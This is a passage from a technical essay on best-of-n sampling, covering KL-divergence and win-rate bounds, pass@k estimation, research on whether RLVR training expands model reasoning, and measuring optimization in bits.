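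| 1,000 | 0.750 | 3.00 | 0.693 | 4.3 | 5.909 |

Someone who saw only the answers of the best-of-1,000 policy would estimate a count of 3 from the win rate and 4.3 from the KL divergence, even with no measurement error. Once the policy always gives the better answer, more draws don't change its output, so the number of draws can't be recovered from it. With point masses, both conversions give lower bounds on the n that actually produced the policy.

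Realistic prompt sets mix the two situations. Suppose half the prompts behave like the coin and half have long, varied answers. Under best-of-64, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats on the coin-like prompts and 3.17 on the others. The average is 1.93 nats, which converts to a count of about 18. The average win rate is 0.867, which converts to a count of 6.5. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula remains an upper bound on KL divergence after averaging over any set of prompts, but the count from inverting it depends heavily on how many of the prompts have only a few plausible answers.

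### When the gap is small and when it is large

Write δ for the largest probability that the base model gives to any single answer. Beirami and colleagues prove that

formula − true KL ≤ 2n(n − 1) × (chance that two base-model draws coincide) ≤ 2n(n − 1)δ

The first of these limits is four times the expected number of matching pairs among n draws. The formula is therefore close to exact when the n samples are almost certainly all different, that is, when n²δ is much less than 1.

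This condition is stricter than necessary. In the main case of their proof, they show that the unevenness within a block running from a to b is at most (n − 1)(b − a)/b nats, and the same limit holds for the remaining blocks. Weighting each block's limit by its chance of containing the winner and adding them up gives a simpler bound of nδ on the gap. With 10,000 equally likely answers and n = 100, the true error is about four millionths of a nat, while the published bound allows nearly 2 nats and the simpler one allows 0.01.

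By this test, Hilton and Gao's conversion of 10 nats into an n of about 60,000 looks sound for summaries. If no single summary has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.06 nats.

For large n, the gap between the formula and the actual KL divergence grows without limit. Let ε be the base model's probability of giving the highest-reward answer. As n grows, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time, and its KL divergence approaches log(1/ε). The formula keeps growing as log n − 1, so the gap is roughly log(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form on the gap. For the coin with n = 1,000, log 500 − 1 is 5.21 nats, and the actual gap is 5.22.

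Between these extremes, the true KL divergence can rise in steps. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the best of five answers has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence first levels off near log 4, because best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common answers. It rises again only when n is large enough to find the rare one. From n = 20 to n = 100, the true KL divergence rises from 1.37 to 1.41 nats, while the formula's value rises from 2.05 to 3.62. On such a plateau, a tiny error in the measured KL divergence could change the inferred n fivefold.

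A second example has 200 answers, the top three with probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The KL divergence levels off twice before n is large enough to find the best answer. Short-answer tasks with one common good answer and one rare excellent answer should behave similarly.

### Estimating the KL divergence from the winning answers

A language model can report the probability of any text it generates, and Beirami and colleagues use this to build a better estimate. Run best-of-n, take the answer it returns, and look up that answer's probability p under the base model. Then calculate

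(1 − p)^n · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − p)^n) · log[(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p]

and average the result over many runs. The second term treats the returned answer as a single block at the top of the ordering, and the first treats everything below it as if it had no point masses. When p is tiny the whole expression reduces to the familiar formula. When np is large it approaches log(1/p), which is the cost of giving one answer every time. For the coin with n = 10 it comes to 0.687 nats, against a true value of 0.685 and a formula value of 1.403.

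If p is the probability of the highest-reward answer, the expression is a proven upper bound. In practice that answer is unknown, so the method uses the probability of the answer that best-of-n returned. The resulting estimate never exceeds the formula, but it can vary a lot between runs. In the examples with a rare best answer, the estimate depends entirely on whether that answer is among the n samples.

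The paper tests the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned open model from Google, with four prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The model had to name the capital of France, turn a statement about tomorrow's rain into a yes/no question, explain what a computer motherboard does, and say how to stay healthy. For the two prompts that produced the least varied answers, the formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the estimator stayed very close to the proven upper bound. At n = 20, the formula gives 2.05 nats. If the top answer to the question about France had a probability of one half, the true KL divergence could not exceed 0.69 nats.

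Beirami and colleagues call these prompts cherry-picked, and their choice of reward also matters. In one set of tests the reward was the base model's own log-likelihood, so the most probable answer was also the best one and ε was as large as possible. In another it was brevity, which tends to favour short and probable answers. A reward for insight or originality might well rank a much rarer answer first, and the probability of the top answer would then limit the KL divergence far less. The tests show that the problem occurs with a real model, but not how common it is across ordinary prompts and rewards.

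The estimator also assumes that different texts have different rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct solution to a math problem and 0 otherwise, and the base model writes a correct solution half the time, in thousands of different wordings. Each wording has a tiny probability, so the estimator returns almost the same number as the formula. But best-of-n doesn't favor one correct solution over another, so its true KL divergence can't exceed log 2. In this case p should be the combined probability of all the tied texts.

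### The win rate under ties

Ties also lower the win rate, though less dramatically. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate never exceeds n/(n + 1). The counting argument that gives this figure without ties also explains the gap. Among the n + 1 draws (n candidates and one opponent), what matters is how many share the highest reward:

- If one draw is alone at the top, it is the opponent with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n then loses the comparison.
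- If two draws tie at the top, the opponent is one of them with probability 2/(n + 1), but this costs best-of-n only half a win. The expected loss is again 1/(n + 1).
- If three tie, the expected loss rises to 1.5/(n + 1), and it keeps rising with each further tie.

A two-way tie therefore does not lower the win rate, which falls below n/(n + 1) only when three or more draws can share the top reward. With the coin and n = 2, all three draws match a quarter of the time, and the win rate is 0.625 instead of 0.667.

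The published bound on this gap is (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two base-model draws coincide, which is at most (n − 1)δ/2. For large n the gap approaches ε/2, so it stays bounded, unlike the KL gap. Converting to a count hides this difference. A win rate of at most 1 − ε/2 means a count of at most 2/ε − 1. If the base model gives the best possible answer once in 100 tries, no policy can have a count above 199 by win rate. A policy that gives that answer every time has a KL divergence of log 100, which converts to a count of 271.

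### Mroueh's proof and its extensions

Beirami and colleagues prove their bound for finitely many answers with distinct rewards. Mroueh removes both restrictions with a proof that compares a base-model answer to the lifetime of one light bulb, and the best of n answers to the lifetime of the last of n bulbs to fail. The KL divergence between the distributions of the last bulb's lifetime and a single bulb's lifetime is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

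Applying a function that never decreases to a lifetime then gives a reward, and choosing among the answers with that reward gives an answer. The *data processing inequality* states that putting two distributions through the same procedure, even a random one, can't increase the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence between the answer distributions is therefore at most the KL divergence between the lifetime distributions. If every step is reversible, the two divergences are equal and the formula is exact. This happens when there are infinitely many possible answers, each with its own reward, and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

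The result still holds when answers tie, as long as best-of-n chooses among the tied answers in the same proportions as the base model. Breaking ties at random ensures this. The result also covers models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

The same argument bounds other measures of distance. With n = 64, the largest possible difference between best-of-n and the base model in the probability of any set of answers is 0.92. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the base model's answers instead of best-of-n's, has a bound of n − 1 − log n, or 59 nats for n = 64, compared with 3.17 nats for the forward direction. The reverse figure is so large because the base model often gives poor answers that best-of-64 almost never returns. Converting a published KL divergence to a count therefore requires knowing its direction.

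Mroueh also shows that if rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. For best-of-9 this limit is 1.62, and the actual gain is 1.49. For best-of-99 the figures are 2.69 and 2.50. Gao and colleagues had found experimentally that proxy reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh's result shows that the tails of the reward distribution limit growth to this rate, so a better training algorithm could not exceed it.

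More recent work correctly cites the formula as an upper bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it to bound how far best-of-n is from the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One term in that distance is best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model, which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

### Soft and blockwise selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the base model and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward). With β = 0 this is the same as sampling from the base model, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The method is meant to limit the damage from an unreliable reward model, since always returning the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high.

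Two groups have published bounds for this procedure, each for a different distance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares it with the ideal policy that multiplies each base-model probability by exp(β × reward). For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal policy to soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n nats, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With β = 2 and n = 64, this is 0.02 nats. With β = 10 and the same n, it is 86 nats, and n would have to be well into the thousands for the bound to be useful. The paper also proves that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. The bound doesn't measure distance from the base model, so it doesn't give a best-of-n count.

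Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, do bound the distance from the base model. For rewards between 0 and R, soft best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

log[ n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βR)) ]

This bound is zero when β is zero and tends to log n as β grows. The paper acknowledges that this limit is nearly a nat looser than the formula for ordinary best-of-n. The bound never exceeds βR, however large n is. With βR = 2 and n = 64, it is 1.9 nats, compared with 3.17 for ordinary best-of-64.

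The ordinary formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is also an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft selection. This is because soft selection never returns an answer that ranks above the best of the same n draws, and its multiplier, like best-of-n's, never falls as reward rises. One can therefore use whichever bound is smaller. For n = 64, the ordinary formula is smaller once βR exceeds about 3.6.

Blockwise selection can move much further from the base model than ordinary best-of-n with the same small n. The model writes n candidate continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best one and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). For a 200-token answer in blocks of 20 tokens with n = 4, the bound is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need an n of nearly 1,600 for the same bound, but the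 blockwise answers may still be worse than the best of 1,600, depending on how well the reward model can judge an unfinished answer.

### Two conjectures

Beirami and colleagues leave two conjectures open. No published paper seems to have settled either, but the first is true and the second is false.

The first conjecture is that their estimator, averaged over many runs, is never below the true KL divergence. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated cases agreed with it. A proof follows from their expression for the gap. The unevenness within a block from a to b depends only on the ratio a/b and shrinks as that ratio approaches 1. The estimator treats a returned answer of probability p as a block from 1 − p to 1. Moving a block of fixed width to the top of the line brings its ratio closer to 1, so the estimator never subtracts more from the formula for that answer than the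 true calculation does, and its average therefore cannot fall below the true KL divergence.

The second conjecture concerns the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Without ties, a best-of-n policy with win rate w has a KL divergence of

log(w/(1 − w)) + 1/w − 2

which is the usual formula with n replaced by w/(1 − w). The conjecture is that ties can never make this trade-off better: a best-of-n policy with win rate w always has at least this much KL divergence. If this were true, the count from KL divergence would never be lower than the count from the win rate for any best-of-n policy. The coin satisfies it, with counts of 4.3 and 3.

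The conjecture fails for a model with four answers whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, from worst to best, when n = 2. Best-of-2 returns these answers with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and their percentiles are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The win rate is 0.652, and the KL divergence is 0.1592 nats, which is below the conjectured minimum of 0.1616 for that win rate. The effective best-of-n count is 1.87 from the win rate and 1.86 from the KL divergence, so the violation is too small to matter in any measurement, but it shows that the conjecture does not hold in general.

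## Pass/fail tasks: how many base-model attempts one trained attempt is worth

On many tasks, such as sums with an answer key or programs with tests, an answer is either right or wrong. All the right answers tie, as do all the wrong ones, so percentiles take only two values and the usual conversion from win rate to count fails. The replacement requires the base model's probability p of solving the problem and the trained policy's probability s.

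Best-of-n with a reward that recognises right answers fails only when all n attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the policy's own chance of failure, 1 − s, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

If the base model succeeds 5% of the time and the trained model 60%, n is 0.916/0.0513, or about 17.9, so one trained attempt is worth about 18 base-model attempts.

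The win rate gives a much lower figure. A wrong answer ties with 95% of base-model answers, so its percentile is 0.475. A right answer beats those 95% and ties with the other 5%, so its percentile is 0.975. The policy's mean percentile is 0.4 × 0.475 + 0.6 × 0.975 = 0.775, which gives a count of 0.775/0.225, or about 3.4. The gap grows on harder problems. With s = 0.6, the win rate can't exceed 0.8, so the count can't exceed 4, even if the base model would need a million attempts.

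Estimating n from KL divergence also gives too low a count, because ties make the divergence of best-of-n smaller than the usual formula gives. For n = 17.9, the formula gives 1.94 nats, but the true value is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14 nats. Using the formula to convert 1.14 nats back to a count would give 7.5.

As before, checking each base-model answer and stopping at the first right one saves attempts. With a limit of 18 attempts, this matches the trained model using about 12 on average.

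On a single problem, the base-model equivalent grows exactly in proportion to the number of trained attempts, as it does for best-of-n policies, so ten trained attempts are worth 179 base-model attempts. If one trained attempt is worth more than one base-model attempt, the trained model therefore stays ahead at any equal number of attempts, and if it is worth less, the base model stays ahead.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

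Researchers usually report these results as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. The effective best-of-n count is the k at which the base model's pass@k equals the trained model's pass@1.

Making k attempts once and noting whether any passed is a very noisy way to estimate pass@k. Putting an observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k is also a mistake, because the result is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The paper's remedy is to make N attempts, with N at least k, count the c successes and calculate

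pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

This is the unbiased estimator from WebGPT with every reward set to 0 or 1. The fraction is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With one success in ten attempts, half of all sets of five include the success, so pass@5 is 0.50, while the plug-in formula gives 0.41.

Changing the sampling temperature can also change the count, even if both models stay the same. Lambert warns in *Lecture 12* that a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100.

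### Converting problem by problem

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems. One can look for the k at which the base model's average pass@k equals the trained model's average pass@1, but, like other pooled counts, that k may not be the right count for any single problem.

Suppose training raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 on half the problems and from 0.001 to 0.1 on the rest. One trained attempt is then worth 3.3 base-model attempts on the first half and 105 on the second. Averaged over all the problems, the base model's success rate with k attempts matches the trained model's with one attempt at k = 7. Putting the average single-attempt success rates, 25% and 50%, into the formula gives 2.4, which is lower than the count for either half.

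That last shortcut gives a lower bound on the k at which the benchmark averages match. The base model's average pass@k rises more slowly than the formula assumes, because some extra attempts go to problems it already solves easily. The bound can be computed even when a paper publishes only average success rates.

When converting problem by problem, the formula again gives an infinite count if the base model never succeeds in the sample or the trained model always does, but the data support only a lower bound. After 256 base-model failures in a row, p could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. With s = 0.6, the count is then at least 78. If the trained model succeeds in all 128 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 97.7%, which supports a count of at least 73 against a base model with p = 0.05. Against that base model, the count is infinite only if s is exactly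 1.

The base rate can also be exactly zero because of top-p, a common sampling setting. At 0.95, top-p discards the least likely next words at each step, up to about 5% of the probability, so the model can never produce some texts. A zero base rate makes the count infinite, but the count could become finite if the evaluator turns top-p off.

If the count is infinite for even one problem, the mean across problems is infinite too, so the median is a better summary. The share of problems with a count below 1 should appear alongside the median, because the base model can overtake the trained one on a benchmark only if such problems exist.

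### Base models that catch up

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether this teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

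Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, at up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. Their mathematics models included LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

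The base models could have guessed some correct answers on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems in a school-level set and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a lucky guess almost never passes programming tests.

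In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, the same team followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of training. On the test problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% before training to 25.1% at step 150 and 28.3% at step 450. These averages imply that a trained attempt was worth at least 2.7 base-model attempts at step 150 and at least 3.1 at step 450. Pass@256 meanwhile fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%.

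The team also measured how far a trained model's pass@1 falls short of the base model's pass@256. If the two were equal, one trained attempt would be worth 256 base-model attempts. With all six training algorithms they tried, the trained model fell short by more than 40 points.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, published enough of the base model's curve to read the equivalent attempts off directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. (The last column interpolates between values of k on a logarithmic scale.)

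| Benchmark | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 2 | Base, k = 4 | Trained, k = 1 | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 77.5% | 2.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 16.0% | 10.8% | 1.8 |

These are small numbers for training that raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13 points. The base model caught up with the trained model between k = 4 and k = 8 on MATH-500 and between k = 8 and k = 16 on AIME 2025. These crossing points differ from the count because they give both models k attempts, while the count compares one trained attempt with several base-model attempts.

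### ProRL and a stricter test of the crossings

ProRL (2025), a reply to Yue and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on diverse subjects for much longer than usual and concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. If so, the crossings might occur only because training stopped too early.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the released ProRL model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem. Yang counted a crossing as real only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some small k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing many values of k.

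| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Base model overtakes at | Lead at k = 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | k = 22 (95% interval 11–61) | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | k = 25 (95% interval 12–63) | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | not by k = 128 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | k = 15, within noise | −0.1 |

ProRL's longer training did not prevent the crossing, at least in mathematics. Yang's test doesn't cover the other subjects in ProRL's training, where ProRL's claim might hold up better.

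The results also pose a problem for Yue and colleagues. Yang re-tested four of their trained models, and all four fell behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74. Only one crossing met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a further correction for the number of models tested. The crossings may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a loss of one or two points.

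Length limits also distort the comparison, because evaluators count an unfinished answer as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), DeepScaleR's base model hit the limit on 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR on 12.2%. On the same problems, the trained model's lead at k = 1 was 19.1 points under that limit but only 7.6 under a limit of 32,000. Much of its advantage at the shorter limit came from finishing within it, so a count based on those data would be too high.

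### Problems that training loses

Training can affect two problems very differently even when the base model solves them equally often, and average curves don't show this. The base model solved two of Yang's AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the first problem, one ProRL attempt is worth about 15 base-model attempts, although uncertainty in the base rate alone allows anything from 9 to 25. On the second, it is worth at most about 0.2.

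Yang found 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and ProRL never did. The published totals imply that ProRL solved only 11 that the base model never did. Without those 33 problems, which make up 3% of the set, the crossing disappears. ProRL usually repeated the same wrong answer on them, and its failures were not due to running out of space or bad formatting. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems from an earlier test, ProRL finished correctly only 17% of the time.

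*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the decline at large k to problems the base model rarely solves. It recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved and the trained model did not. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

This happens partly because GRPO rarely samples a correct answer to such problems. If p is 0.01, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers in a group fail. Every answer's reward then equals the group's average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update, while easier problems continue to change the model.

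*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of interference. In the theorem, the model has a fixed set of strategies shared by all problems, and training shifts probability towards strategies that succeed more often on average. Suppose strategy A solves nine problems out of ten, strategy B solves only the tenth, and the base model uses each half the time. If training raises A's share to 90%, average pass@1 rises from 50% to 82%. One trained attempt is then worth 3.3 base-model attempts on each of the nine problems but only 0.15 on the tenth, and the base model's average pass@k overtakes the trained model's at k = 4.

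Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problem that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem, so the count for that problem falls below 1. The base model is certain to overtake the trained model only if the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success.

The theorem doesn't justify Liu's broader conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. It assumes that training only changes how often a network uses its existing strategies, which rules out new ones. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, moving probability to it causes no losses.

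### Evidence for new ability

Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so. They attribute this loss to continued training on problems that are already easy to solve in many attempts. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

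They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, using a version of the algorithm that makes failed answers less likely even when no answer succeeds. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A method they built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, though that is three more problems out of 30. The decline at large k thus seems to depend on how the model is trained.

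Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then runs GRPO. Three rounds raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, 226 became solvable.

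A problem can look newly solvable by chance. If training leaves p at 1 in 500, the model has a 24% chance of failing all 256 attempts before training and succeeding at least once in 256 afterwards. But it is equally likely to do the reverse. The totals in Cai and colleagues' paper imply that only 38 cases went from solved to unsolved, against 226 in the other direction, so chance can't explain the result.

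A better objection is that the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ability. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beats its base model at every k they tested, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Another is that the base scores are suspiciously low. One of the five, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, got 15.2% on MATH500 and 0% on AIME 2024 at k = 1, although DeepSeek reports that it solves most AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt. A tight length limit or a formatting problem could have caused this, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish or present an answer.

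### What the two readings predict for the count

If training concentrates what the base model could already do, one trained attempt should be worth a modest number of base-model attempts on most problems and less than one on some. Problems that the base model fails even in thousands of attempts should mostly stay unsolved. If training adds new ability, the trained model should reliably solve some of those problems, with counts too large to confirm by sampling the base model. More training on varied problems should then increase the number of these newly solved problems without causing as many losses elsewhere.

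The evidence from ordinary RLVR on small models fits the first reading better. Across a whole benchmark, one trained attempt is often worth about 2 or 3 base-model attempts, and ProRL lost three times as many problems as it gained in Yang's test. This may not be a general limit, though, because AceReason stayed ahead through k = 128 and altered training recipes have produced gains.

The readings are also less distinct than they appear in the argument. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible answer some probability, so a "new" answer can only be one that was very unlikely before training. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one half, one trained attempt is worth about 693,000 base-model attempts. One researcher could call this concentration, because the solution was already in the base model's distribution, while another who agrees on the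 count could call it a new ability, because nobody would have found the solution by sampling.

Measuring such large counts takes far more samples than most studies draw. As Yang notes, 256 attempts usually produce no successes whether p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If the trained model solves the problem half the time, one of its attempts is worth about 693 base-model attempts at the first rate and 69,300 at the second. Yang therefore extended one comparison to k = 4,096, using 3,000 new problems and several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they were 10 to 17 problems behind, although each confidence interval included zero. A version trained on reference solutions was 24 problems ahead, and its interval did not include zero.

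## Reading rank as bits of optimization

Very large counts are easier to compare as base-2 logarithms, or bits. A trained attempt equivalent to 693 base-model attempts scores about 9.4 bits, and one equivalent to 69,300 scores about 16.1. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization on a scale like this in 2008. However, people now use "bits" for several different quantities, whose values for best-of-64 range from 4.6 to 6.8.

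### Yudkowsky's measure

The score is −log₂ p, where p is the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Calculating p requires a ranking of the outcomes and some way of weighing them, such as counting. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits by counting, because two of the eight are at least as good, so p = 1/4. Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008), which introduced the idea, equates 20 bits with hitting a target of one in a million. *Measuring Optimization Power*, published a month later, justifies the logarithm on the grounds that most optimized things are so improbable. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

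The share p of base-model samples that are at least as good as an answer includes every tie, while a percentile counts each tie as half. If the base model solves a pass/fail problem 5% of the time, a right answer therefore scores log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and a wrong answer scores 0. Without ties, p is 1 − u, where u is the answer's percentile as a fraction.

### Replacing the count with the base model

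Counting every possible outcome equally gives enormous scores for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 texts of 100 tokens, nearly all gibberish. If a sensible text has about ten plausible choices at each step, and the ranking puts every sensible text above all the gibberish, then even the worst sensible text scores about 1,229 bits. If the base model writes all the sensible texts equally often, an answer in the top 2% of its samples scores only 5.6 bits more.

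*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if one takes no action or some default action. The share p then becomes the chance of doing at least this well by default. For a trained model, the obvious default is the base model, and using it removes the 1,229 bits from the example and leaves the 5.6.

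Yudkowsky's definition also allows outcomes to be weighted by probability instead of simply counted, but the probabilities are supposed to describe a world without optimization. A base model's probabilities don't, because pretraining and often several later stages of training have already optimized the model heavily. Bits measured against a base model therefore cover only the selection beyond what that model already does.

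A better base model therefore lowers the score of the same answer. If an old model matches or beats the answer 2% of the time and a newer one does so 20% of the time, the answer scores 5.6 bits against the old model and 2.3 against the newer one. Replacing a base model with its own best-of-10 policy makes very good answers about ten times as common, so each of them scores about log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, lower.

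Yudkowsky describes the same effect in people's judgments. A solution that a chimpanzee could not find can seem obvious to a human, who then gives little credit for finding it. He suggests that this is one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress, because they were measuring programs against what any person finds easy.

### Three figures for best-of-64

The first figure is log₂ 64, which is exactly 6. It measures the number of draws, and each doubling of n adds one bit.

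The second is Yudkowsky's measure, −log₂(1 − u), averaged over the answers that best-of-64 returns. It equals the harmonic number H₆₄ divided by ln 2, or 6.84 bits. The third is the KL divergence, which is 4.58 bits by the usual formula.

The average score exceeds 6 because each winner is scored before averaging, which gives more weight to rare, very lucky winners. Averaging the share of base-model answers that beat the winner, then converting to bits, gives only 6.02, since that share averages 1/65 and log₂ 65 is 6.02. A winner in the top 1 in 10,000 scores 13.3 bits, which noticeably raises the average score but hardly changes the average share. For large n, the average score is 0.83 bits above log₂ n. The median winner scores 6.54 bits.

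KL divergence is lower than the rank score because it averages the logarithm of best-of-64's multiplier, 64·u^63. The multiplier is at most 64, so its logarithm is at most 6 bits, while the rank score has no upper bound.

| Winner's position among base-model answers | Rank score, −log₂(1 − u) | log₂ of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 4.32 | 1.34 |
| Top 1 in 64 | 6.00 | 4.57 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 |
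| Average over all winners | 6.84 | 4.58 |

The two scales also have different baselines. The base model has a KL divergence of 0 from itself, but its answers have an average rank score of 1.44 bits, because half of them score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2, and so on. A model on which training had no effect should therefore also average 1.44 bits. Best-of-64 averages 5.40 bits more than that.

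### Threshold selection

Threshold selection from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each answer in that fraction by 1/q, so its KL divergence is exactly −log₂ q bits. The average rank score is about 1.44 bits higher, because −log₂ q is the score of the worst acceptable answer. For each returned answer, 1 − u equals q·v, where v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its score is therefore −log₂ q − log₂ v, and the average of −log₂ v is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

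| | Best-of-64 | Threshold selection, top 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ of the average number of draws | 6 | 6 |
| log₂ of the count from the win rate | 6 | 6.99 |
| Average rank score (bits) | 6.84 | 7.44 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 4.58 | 6 |

Best-of-64 and threshold selection both use 64 draws on average, but threshold selection scores higher on everything else.

### Which figure answers which question

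Log₂ of the effective count measures how much sampling from the base model would match a policy. The average rank score measures how rarely the base model would do as well, against a baseline of 1.44 bits, which the base model gets without any selection. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed.

KL divergence is also the average strength of the evidence that an answer came from the policy and not from the base model. Yudkowsky claims that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that this reasoning repeats a fallacy behind p-values, because it uses the probability of an outcome at least this good instead of the probability of the particular outcome. If every optimizer under consideration would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against optimization, even though luck would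 produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The objection is correct, and it applies to best-of-64. An answer at the 90th percentile is evidence against best-of-64, even though it scores 3.3 bits. The base model is about 12 times as likely as best-of-64 to produce an answer there, because best-of-64 nearly always does better. Only answers above roughly the 93.6th percentile favour best-of-64. The logarithm of the multiplier is positive for those answers and negative for the ones below, and its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence.

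Confusing the three figures can cause large errors. Suppose somebody reports that training applied "6 bits of optimization", and the policy has the best-of-n shape. Then n is 64 if the figure is log₂ n, about 35 if it is the average rank score, and about 173 if it is the KL divergence.

### How much better an outcome is

Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI would be nothing to fear if its solution were ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

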